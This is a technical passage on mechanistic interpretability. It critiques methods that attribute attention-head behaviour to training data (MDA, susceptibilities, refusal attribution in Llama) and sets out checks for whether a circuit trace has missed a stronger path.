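Path searches can find the attention heads that carry an effect, but not the training text that shaped those heads. To find that text, Chen and colleagues developed Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA), which ranks training samples by their estimated effect on a single head. To reduce computation, MDA counts only changes to the head's own weights and leaves out effects that reach the head through earlier components.

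### Ranking training samples for one head

MDA replaces the output score in an influence function with a measure of how well one head performs its function. It works in four steps:

1. It selects a head with a recognisable function, such as an induction head, which continues repeated sequences.
2. It defines a probe $f$, a differentiable score for that function.
3. It computes the gradient of the probe, the gradient of each sample's loss and the curvature of the training loss, all with respect to the head's weights $\theta_h$ alone.
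4. It combines these into a score for each training sample $z$ and ranks the samples.

The score is

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f^{\top}\,\hat H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)$$

where $\hat H_h$ is the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature of the training loss. The minus sign is there because the score describes giving $z$ more weight, not removing it. A positive score means that the sample should strengthen the head's function.

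For an induction head, the probe uses repeated random blocks of tokens. It measures how much the head's output directly raises the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared. For a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, the probe measures the average attention on the preceding token. Only the query and key matrices affect this attention, so MDA ignores the head's other weights.

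Chen and colleagues make a further approximation inside the induction head. They treat the query and key matrices as one block, because their product determines where the head attends. They treat the value and output matrices as two separate blocks and add the three scores. They consider the remaining interactions negligible but don't measure them.

### Direct and indirect effects

A head's behaviour depends on its own weights and on the vectors it receives, which earlier components produce. Write $a$ for those vectors and $\theta_u$ for the weights of an upstream component $u$. To first order, a training sample changes the probe by

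$$\Delta f \approx \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_h} f\cdot\Delta\theta_h}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{u}\nabla_a f^{\top}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta_u}\,\Delta\theta_u}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The sum covers the embeddings and every earlier head and MLP. Each derivative $\partial a/\partial\theta_u$ is itself a sum over all the paths from that component to the head. (The induction probe also uses the matrix that converts vectors into logits, which adds one more term.)

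MDA keeps only the direct term. It also estimates $\Delta\theta_h$ from the head's own block of the curvature matrix, so the score is an estimate for a model in which only this head can learn.

The omission can reverse a ranking. Take two samples with these invented effects:

| | Direct | Indirect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sample B | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so MDA could rank one sample above another that has a larger full effect. Suppose the probe is $f = pq$, where $p$ is the strength of the previous-token head, $q$ is the strength of the induction head, and both are 1. Sample A raises $q$ by 0.2 and $p$ by 0.5. Sample B raises $q$ by 0.4 but lowers $p$ by 0.1. MDA ranks B first because B raises $q$ more, but A has more than twice the full effect under the linear approximation (0.7 versus 0.3). The exact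 changes in $f$ are 0.8 for A and 0.26 for B, so the order doesn't depend on the approximation.

### Why the method leaves out the path

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training data also affects a head through upstream components. They argue that adding up influence along the whole path would introduce substantial noise and could not separate direct from indirect effects when a previous-token head feeds an induction head.

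The argument about noise is plausible. In Pythia-14M, the smallest model the researchers tested, the induction head they studied is in the fourth of six layers and has about 16,000 weights. The three layers below it have about 590,000, excluding embeddings. If every weight added an independent error of the same size, including those layers would make the total error about six times as large. But those layers also carry real influence, and the researchers don't measure whether including it would improve or worsen the ranking. A compromise would be to add only the term for the previous-token head, which has no more weights than the induction head.

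The argument about separating the effects is weaker. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the probe for each upstream component separately, so the source of each term is known before the terms are summed. In the example, $q\,\Delta p$ comes through the previous-token head and $p\,\Delta q$ is the direct part.

The reason the sample changed the previous-token head is still ambiguous. On repetitive text, a better previous-token head may lower the loss only because the induction head uses it. In that case, the gradient that improves the previous-token head arrives through the induction head, and one could credit the improvement to either head. This resembles the choice between two ways of dividing influence among layers. Sample A's full effect is 0.7 under either choice, so the ambiguity is a good reason to report the terms separately but not to drop one of them.

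### Data from earlier in training

Scoring the whole training run would take too much computation, so Chen and colleagues scored only the samples from a window of training steps around the head's formation:

| Model | Steps scored for the previous-token head | Steps scored for the induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0–1,199 | 1,000–1,999 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,099 | 0–1,199 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–899 | 0–999 |
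| Pythia-160M | 0–699 | 0–799 |

In Pythia-14M, a sample from step 500 could help build the previous-token head that the induction head later relies on, but it would get no score for the induction head. In the three larger models, the window starts at step 0, so early samples get a score, but only for their direct effect, which may be tiny early in training. In the product $pq$, the direct term is $p\,\Delta q$, which is zero for every sample until a previous-token head forms.

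Chen and colleagues found high-scoring samples spread evenly over the window, although the induction score rose sharply partway through. They concluded that the head forms by steady accumulation, not in response to a few special samples. The even spread is weak evidence for this. Their published algorithm scores all samples at one set of weights, and the training data is shuffled, so the scores would probably look even however the head formed.

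A second experiment replaced the high-scoring samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring samples from earlier or later steps. All the replacements worked better than random ones. This shows that it doesn't matter which step a sample originally came from. But because the replacements all went into the same 100 steps, the experiment didn't test whether a sample has the same effect whenever the model sees it.

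Influence scores may depend on when in training they are measured. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that the influence of one sample on another can change sign during training and peak sharply when the model moves between stages of learning. They report such changes in a toy model and, at the level of tokens, in language models. A score measured at one point in training could therefore have the wrong sign for another point.

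### Retraining without the top samples

The strongest evidence for MDA comes from retraining. Chen and colleagues retrained the four Pythia models with the original seeds and data order, changing only how the model used the top-ranked samples. In one set of runs, they masked the samples' gradients so the model learned nothing from them. In another, they inserted extra copies at a chosen step. They usually selected just under 10% of the samples in the window, though for the induction head in Pythia-160M they repeated about 12%.

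Masking the top samples delayed or weakened the formation of both kinds of head, and repeating them sped it up. Masking or repeating the same number of random samples made little difference. But the models eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers masked or repeated the top samples. Chen and colleagues describe these samples as necessary, but this result suggests that they mainly affect how quickly a head forms.

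The induction score also kept rising when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples in the window. This suggests that the learning signal is spread widely through the data. It doesn't show that the head can form without high-scoring samples, because the remaining 5% still included some.

The top samples were full of repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, code and strings of meaningless characters. To check whether any repetitive text would have worked as well, Chen and colleagues used a control group matched for repeated two- and three-token sequences, entropy and subject area. The samples that MDA chose still had the largest effect. The ranking was also largely stable across random seeds. It worked less well when the probe measured only where the head attended, not what it wrote.

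The induction score is based on attention patterns, so the researchers also checked the head's effect on predictions. They set the head's output to zero and measured how much the logit of the correct token fell. This drop grew over the same steps as the induction score and ranked the experimental conditions in the same order, so the interventions changed what the head contributed to predictions as well as where it attended.

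The researchers also had a language model extract patterns from the top samples for Pythia-14M and write programs that generated similar text. Inserting this synthetic text raised the final induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. In Pythia-160M, text based on these patterns raised the score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on patterns from Pythia-160M's own top samples raised it only to 0.521. The useful property therefore seems to be a general kind of repetition, and ranking samples for a particular head is one way to find it.

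### What retraining leaves open about paths

All the weights can change during retraining, so these experiments measure the full effect of the data, both direct and indirect. As a group, samples with high direct scores have a much larger full effect than random samples, which is good evidence that the ranking is useful.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that the ranking is complete. A sample like A, with a small direct effect and a large indirect one, could be among the 90% that the researchers didn't select, and neither masking nor repeating the top samples would reveal it. The experiments also don't compare MDA's ranking with one that includes the indirect terms, or show how the effect reached the induction head. If the chosen samples also strengthened the previous-token head, the induction score would have risen even if the induction head's own weights hadn't changed. Freezing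 the earlier layers during part of the retraining would help separate the direct and indirect effects.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the scores were specific to the target. They took the 100,000 top samples for one induction head in Pythia-14M and scored them for every other head. The samples also scored high for other induction heads, but about ten times lower for most of the remaining heads. This test uses the same direct scores, so it can't detect influence that passes from one head to another. The researchers call the method a first-order approximation, not a complete causal analysis of the model.

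Single heads also become less reliable targets as models grow. In Pythia-14M, the interventions changed the heads' induction scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose, as though those heads had taken over its role. Someone who measured only the first head would conclude that the data had weakened induction, even if the model as a whole could still perform it.

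Some indirect evidence supports the last part of the path, from the head to the model's behaviour. When the researchers changed the training data to strengthen or weaken induction heads, the models' ability to use earlier context improved or declined at the same time. But the data could also have affected that ability through other components, and the researchers accept that hidden common causes are possible.

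Applying MDA to two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, took 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively. The highest-ranked samples included word lists, tables of monthly figures and repeated templates, the kind of text one would expect to train an induction head. Retraining models of this size was too expensive, so the ranking is untested in models with more than 160 million parameters.

### Tracing fine-tuning data to refusals

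MDA needs a component whose function researchers already understand. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes a method for behaviours without a known circuit and applies it to refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its target is a simple linear model that predicts the log-probability of a reply beginning "I can't" from the activity of 75 sparse features in one layer. With feature activity in a matrix $X$, with one row per prompt, and the log-probabilities in $Y$, the coefficients are

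$$W = U^{-1}X^{\top}Y, \qquad U = X^{\top}X + \lambda I$$

where $\lambda$ limits the size of the coefficients. For each of 200 fine-tuning pairs (a prompt and a response), the researchers took one small training step and measured the changes $\Delta X$ and $\Delta Y$. The coefficients then change by approximately

$$\Delta W \approx \underbrace{U^{-1}\big(\Delta X^{\top}Y - \Delta U\,W\big)}_{\text{feature activation}} + \underbrace{U^{-1}X^{\top}\Delta Y}_{\text{output probability}}, \qquad \Delta U = \Delta X^{\top}X + X^{\top}\Delta X$$

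The training step updates the whole model, so $\Delta X$ includes the effects of all the upstream weights. In this respect the method is more complete than MDA, although it doesn't identify which upstream component caused the change. The method also covers only a single step from the current weights, not a full fine-tuning run.

The two terms that the researchers call pathways are not separate routes through the model. Suppose there is one prompt and one feature with activity 2, the output score is always twice the activity, and $\lambda$ is left out. The coefficient is $4/2 = 2$. If a training step raises the activity to 2.2, the score rises to 4.4 and the coefficient stays at 2. The formula assigns −0.2 to feature activation and +0.2 to output probability, for a total of zero, even though the whole effect on the output passed through the feature. Zero is correct for the coefficient, but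 it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the training step made refusal more likely.

In one reported result, training on refusals of harmful requests and training on ordinary helpful answers changed the activity of a feature that responds to questions about religious and ethnic groups by similar amounts. The refusals had a greater influence on the coefficient because they changed the output probability more. The result doesn't show that the extra change in probability bypassed the feature.

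The split follows from the formula for $W$, and the researchers did not test it by changing one term while holding the other fixed. In tests of other parts of the method, the linear model classified 64% to 70% of held-out prompts correctly. On the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it reached 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for always giving the more common answer. The influence rankings were fairly stable between two large sets of harmful prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but much less stable with sets of 2,000.

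The researchers also used the scores to find training pairs that mainly affected unintended features, removed them and fine-tuned the model again. Another language model then judged the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals that were warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
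| Pairs removed by a numerical rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Pairs removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The numerical rule improved accuracy by one answer in 200. Human review improved it by nine, but this result also depends on the reviewers' judgement. The experiment used a single seed and included no comparison with random removals of the same size. The remaining sets also differed in size and balance of harmful and harmless prompts. The results suggest that the scores can help people find unsuitable training pairs, but they give little information about the two pathways.

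### Susceptibilities

Another line of research reaches components without inverting a Hessian. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how the region of good weights around a trained model would change if the training data shifted slightly. They explore this region with a noisy version of gradient descent that stays close to the trained weights. For a head $C$ and a token $y$ in context $x$, they define the susceptibility as

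$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the increase in the overall loss $L$ when only the head's weights vary, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. After the average over tokens is subtracted, a negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

This is closely related to an influence function. If the training loss is quadratic near the final weights, the covariance between two losses with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ is proportional to $g_1^{\top}H^{-1}g_2$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. Susceptibilities differ because $\phi_C$ has zero gradient at a minimum, so to leading order they depend on the curvature of the token's loss with respect to the head's weights, not on its gradient. They describe how tightly the data constrains a head, whereas MDA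 estimates how the data changes the head's performance. Because $\phi_C$ holds the weights outside the head fixed, susceptibilities also largely leave out indirect effects through upstream weights.

Susceptibilities have the advantage of showing which heads respond to data in similar ways. Baker and colleagues computed them for all 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with three million parameters and looked for the main patterns of variation. The second pattern separated five heads from the rest: the two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token. These five heads make up the known induction circuit, and the same grouping appeared in all four training runs. The pattern explained less than 2% of the variation, though, because the heads' responses were mostly alike. It also doesn't show the strength or direction of the connections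 between the five heads.

The method is feasible for somewhat larger models. For 384 heads at one point in training, Baker and colleagues give costs of about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. They expect larger models will need more sophisticated analysis to reveal their structure.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the second pattern by retraining. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher weights made them form earlier and more strongly, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

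This effect is much stronger than the delay that Chen and colleagues saw, probably because the tokens had zero weight throughout training and not just in a short window. The zero weight also changed the heads' susceptibilities to other kinds of token, such as numbers and word endings, so the intervention was not perfectly targeted.

The previous-token heads changed in much the same way as the induction heads, so the same data shapes both ends of the connection between them. The indirect term that MDA omits could matter most in this situation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the change in the induction heads came through the previous-token heads.

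A second experiment by Wang and Murfet shows that a retraining test can succeed even when the account of the mechanism is wrong. They trained small transformers to recognise balanced brackets. The models could fit the training data either by checking that the brackets nest properly or just by counting whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. According to the theory they use, training favours the solution whose weights the data constrains less tightly. They therefore added strings intended to constrain the counting solution more tightly and push models towards nesting.

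Models did shift towards nesting, with average accuracy on strings that distinguish the two rules rising from 0.310 to 0.497 across 100 retrained models. This rise alone would have suggested that the explanation was right. But when the researchers measured the constraint, they found that it had loosened for both solutions, and much more for nesting. They had made nesting easier instead of making counting harder, perhaps because the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction.

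## Checking whether a trace has missed a strong path

The bracket experiment showed that a trace can pass a retraining test even when its account of the mechanism is wrong, so a finished trace needs several kinds of check. It makes sense to run them in the order below, since only the last requires retraining.

| Check | Sign that the trace has missed something |
|---|---|
| Rank every path exactly on a small model or a coarse graph | The path that the search chose isn't at the top of the full ranking |
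| Intervene on a random sample of what the trace discarded | A discarded edge has an effect as large as those on the traced path |
| Keep only the traced part, then remove only the traced part | The traced part can't reproduce the output, or the rest of the model still can |
| Repeat with other prompts, data samples and search seeds | The path changes although the behaviour stays the same |
| Retrain without the chosen training examples, and without random ones | The output changes but the traced path doesn't, or random removals have as large an effect |

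### Exact answers on a small graph

Comparing a search's results with an exact ranking of paths gives its miss rate. If a greedy search misses the strongest path on 30 of 200 short inputs, its miss rate is 15%, give or take about five percentage points. The rate could be higher in a larger graph, which has more paths to miss. It also helps to record the strength of the chosen path relative to the strongest one, because choosing a path that is almost as strong does little harm.

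Ranking single edges exactly is feasible in somewhat larger models. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) computed exact edge effects for GPT-2 small, which takes two forward passes per edge for each input. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so 100 prompts would need 6.4 million passes. An exact ranking can reveal a strong edge that the search dropped, but it doesn't show how edges combine into paths.

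Benchmarks are another source of exact answers, but only some can detect a missed path. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of scoring circuits. Benchmarks built on models with a known mechanism, such as Tracr's compiled programs or InterpBench's semi-synthetic models, compare the circuit with that mechanism, so they can count missing edges. MIB, a benchmark for ordinary language models, rewards circuits that perform well with few components. If two strong paths do the same job, a circuit that leaves one out would score better under that rule because it is smaller and performs equally well.

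### How much a random sample can rule out

If 5% of the discarded edges had large effects, a random sample of 59 would miss all of them with probability $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. Testing 59 random edges and finding no large effect therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the discarded edges have large effects. Among 10,000 discarded edges, almost 500 could still have large effects.

A single strong edge is much harder to find. A random sample of $n$ edges out of 10,000 contains it with probability $n/10{,}000$, so a 95% chance of catching it takes 9,500 tests:

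| Strong edges among 10,000 discarded | Tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | about 290 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Random sampling can therefore show that a search routinely discards strong edges, but not that a particular trace is complete. The problem is worse for whole paths, as the comparison with random patterns in BERT illustrated.

Testing components in groups can be much faster than testing them one at a time. Kramár and colleagues tried a hierarchical search that patches blocks of components together, then divides the blocks with the largest effects. If only one component among 10,000 had any effect, dividing by three each time would find it in about 27 runs. However, two components with effects of +5 and −5 would cancel if they were in the same block, and the search would not divide it. Regrouping the components at random reduces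 this risk. Two such components fall into different halves about half the time, so five random splits have a 97% chance of separating them at least once.

Some exact tests should also target components whose estimates are likely to be misleading. Zhang and Wang's reliability score can select them, but it divides by the gradient estimate, so it becomes unstable when that estimate is close to zero. False negatives often have estimates near zero, and for these the absolute size of the second-order term is a better guide.

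### AtP\*'s diagnostic for missed components

The diagnostic that Kramár and colleagues designed for AtP\* sets an upper limit on the effect of any component that the method has missed. It works as follows:

1. It sets aside the components with the highest AtP\* scores, which will get exact tests anyway.
2. It patches a random subset of the remaining components all at once and records the change in the output. Each component joins the subset with a small probability $p$, such as 1% or 3%.
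3. It repeats this many times with new subsets.
4. For each component, it subtracts the average change in the runs without it from the average change in the runs with it. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
5. It finds the smallest threshold $\theta$ at which the data rule out, with the chosen confidence, that any remaining component has an effect of $\theta$ or more.

Step 5 reverses the usual statistical test. The usual null hypothesis is that an effect is zero, but here it is that the effect is at least $\theta$, since a large effect is what the researcher wants to rule out. For component $n$, the test statistic is

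$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_n^{+} - \bar{i}_n^{-}|}{\sqrt{(s_n^{+})^2/m_n^{+} + (s_n^{-})^2/m_n^{-}}}$$

where $\bar{i}_n^{+}$, $s_n^{+}$ and $m_n^{+}$ are the mean change, its standard deviation and the number of runs with the component, and the minus signs mark the runs without it. A high value is evidence that the effect is below $\theta$. The conclusion that no component is large requires ruling out every one of them, so the component with the weakest evidence determines the overall confidence.

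Suppose a million components remain, $p$ is 1%, and there are 10,000 runs, so each component is included in about 100 of them. If the output change has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.05. For a component with an estimate of 0.08, the 95% limit is $0.08 + 1.66 \times 0.05 \approx 0.16$. But the largest of a million estimates would be around 0.25 by chance even if every true effect were zero, so the overall limit would be about 0.33. Four times as many runs would halve that limit. Testing every component exactly would take a million runs.

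Kramár and colleagues ran the diagnostic on Pythia-12B after setting aside the top 1,024 components. On one pair of prompts, it identified the largest false negative fairly early. On a set of many prompts with no large false negative, the limit kept falling as the sample grew. If the limit stays above the effects on the traced path, either the trace has missed something or the sample is too small. The next step is to test the components with the highest individual limits exactly.

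The diagnostic assumes that effects roughly add up. If $I_n$ is the true effect of component $n$ and $\sigma_{nj}$ its interaction with component $j$, the expected estimate is

$$I_n + p\sum_{j\neq n}\sigma_{nj}$$

A component with an effect of 0.5 and interactions totalling −50 would have an expected estimate of zero at $p = 0.01$. Lowering $p$ reduces this bias, but each component then appears in fewer runs. The test also assumes that the changes are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the runs, might be more reliable but would take more computation.

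A component whose strong paths cancel would pass this check even if the limit were accurate, because the limit applies to the component's total effect. Comparing each component's total effect with its direct effect on the output, which is easy to compute, can reveal some of these cases.

### Testing whether the traced part is sufficient and necessary

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests for circuits:

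- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the performance of the remaining model should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers had added at random.

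Independence is the most useful test for finding missed paths. If the remaining model still does well on the same prompts as the full model, some of the relevant information must be flowing outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
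| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a range of years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both GPT-2 circuits left out relevant information even though they contained unnecessary edges, so a large circuit can still be incomplete. Removing about half the edges in the years circuit and a fifth of those in the names circuit did not make either circuit less faithful to the model.

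Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no discrepancy. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real discrepancy, so a pass based on few prompts is weak evidence.

They also ran easier tests against 100 random circuits, where at their settings a circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, which is good evidence that the two circuits capture something real. But when the replacement activations came from another prompt, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This didn't happen when the replacements were zero. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore a poor measure of its share of an effect.

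Removal tests also need to cover more than one edge at a time. In GPT-2, Chen, Jin and colleagues found a chain of three edges, running from the input through the first MLP and an attention head in layer 10 to the output, that chose the right name 86.7% of the time with every other edge set to zero. They then removed its edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|
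| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Testing one edge at a time would suggest that none of the edges matters. Cutting any one edge already breaks the path, so the collapse after a second cut must involve other paths that use the same edges. A path with 12 edges has only 66 pairs of edges, so testing every pair takes little computation.

The two directions of patching, replacing activations and restoring them, can each miss components that the other would find, as the earlier example with two heads showed. It therefore makes sense to run both tests.

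### Repeating the trace

Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the data changes. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were choosing a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

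| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Random resample of the same data, 100 times | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The errors in the last column aren't fully comparable because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model had errors of about 75% on that task, so leaving the task out probably lowered the average error.

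Some of the variation comes from the model itself, so an edge can be strong on one prompt and weak on another even without any approximation. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often about half its mean. Edge attribution patching raised the standard deviation above the mean in many cases.

The method's settings also had a large effect. On the years task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of seven configurations gave circuits with errors of 19% or 20%, yet one circuit with 10 edges and another with 28 had only three edges in common. The error alone is no reason to prefer either. On the name task the errors were 69% or more, so we can infer little from the instability there about how stable an accurate trace would be.

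Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should count as stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, which corresponds to sharing about 89% of edges. For a trace, counting how often the whole path reappears is more useful. If each of a path's four edges appeared independently in 72% of resamples, the whole path would appear in only 27%. Strong edges are probably more stable than in this example, since small changes in the data mainly affect edges near the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues also accept that a changing circuit may have a stable core.

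Results for individual prompts also matter, because averaging over many prompts hides components that matter only for some of them. Kramár and colleagues found components that mattered only for a particular name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives evidence that different wordings of the name task produce systematically different circuits. A path that appears for only one wording may still be correct, but any claim about it should be limited to that wording.

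Arbitrary choices in the search also need to be varied. Chen, Jin and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer, keeping its threshold fixed. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. If a path disappears when the heads are visited in a different order, the search hasn't shown that the path dominates.

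### Retraining with random controls

The checks so far cover the components but not the link from training examples to changed weights. Testing that link means removing the chosen examples, retraining with the original seed and data order, and comparing the result with random removals of the same number of similar examples. By luck alone, the chosen examples would have a larger effect than all of 19 random sets 1 time in 20. With fewer random sets, a simple ranking can't reach the usual 5% significance level.

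One way to test the traced path, and not just the change in output, is to patch the activations along it from the original model into the model retrained without the examples. If removing the examples lowers an output score from 3.0 to 2.0 and the patch brings it back to 2.8, the patched path can account for about 80% of the change. If the score stays near 2.0, either most of the effect travelled through other paths or other changes in the retrained model stop the patch from working. The test works only if the attention heads keep their roles during retraining.

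### What a proof can guarantee

A proof could remove the chance of a miss that sampling always leaves, but only for the property proved and the inputs considered. Proving that a circuit gives the same answer as the full model for every input in some range would show that the circuit is sufficient for those inputs, but a stronger path could still exist outside it, as in the example of the five voters. Proving that a search returns the same circuit after small changes to the data wouldn't rule out a missed path either, since a search can miss the same path every time.

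A bound on the error of attribution patching would be more directly useful. Zhang and Wang derive one for a single component:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \leq \tfrac{1}{2}|\delta^{\top}H\delta| + \tfrac{1}{6}L_3\|\delta\|^3$$

The left side is the gap between the true effect and the gradient estimate. The first term on the right is the size of the second-order correction. In the second term, $L_3$ bounds how quickly the Hessian of the output score can change as the activation moves by $\delta$. If the gradient estimate is 0.01 and the two terms on the right are 0.02 and 0.03, the true effect can't exceed 0.06.

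In practice nobody knows $L_3$, so Zhang and Wang estimated it by measuring the Hessian at three points. The resulting limit on the error beyond the second-order term held for 82% of the component and prompt pairs they tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A true bound would always hold, so at these model sizes the formula is useful as a warning but doesn't guarantee a limit on the error. Ranking all the paths in a small graph exactly is still the most direct way to guarantee that a search hasn't missed a stronger one.

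### When several circuits can do the same job

More fundamentally, there may be no single path to find. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits that could choose the right name with every other edge set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 edges. Across nine benchmark tasks, the overlap between two such circuits was 4% to 11%. They conclude that circuit discovery finds one of many possible mechanisms.

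If so, "the dominant path" could just mean whichever path the search happened to find. The results show that a sufficient circuit need not be unique, but they are weaker evidence that the model has no dominant path. The two circuits shared 96 edges despite the penalty, about twice the 46 expected for random circuits of the same sizes. In 20 runs, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, where chance would give practically none, and those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. Three of them form a chain that Chen, Jin and colleagues could avoid only by treating the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

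The two circuits also don't work as independent backups. Removing the first left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy fell to 46%, close to guessing. The overlap between circuits also depends on what they are required to reproduce. With another method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between circuits for the name task was 6% when they only had to select the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's full output distribution. Some of the variety therefore comes from requiring the circuits to reproduce very little of the model's output.

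Path strength avoids most of this problem because it doesn't depend on which paths are sufficient. Each derivative has one value on a fixed input and graph, so each path has one strength. Méloux and colleagues similarly point out that a component's effect has an exact value once the input and its corrupted version are fixed. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever its score exceeds 3, and two paths contribute 5 and 4. Either path is enough, so two different circuits could explain the answer, but the first path is still stronger.

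The objection still applies when no path is clearly the strongest. If the top path carries 2.1% of the effect and the next carries 2.0%, a small change to the prompt could reverse their order, so calling the first one dominant would be misleading. A trace should therefore include the top path's share of the effect, its lead over the second, and the prompt and graph used.
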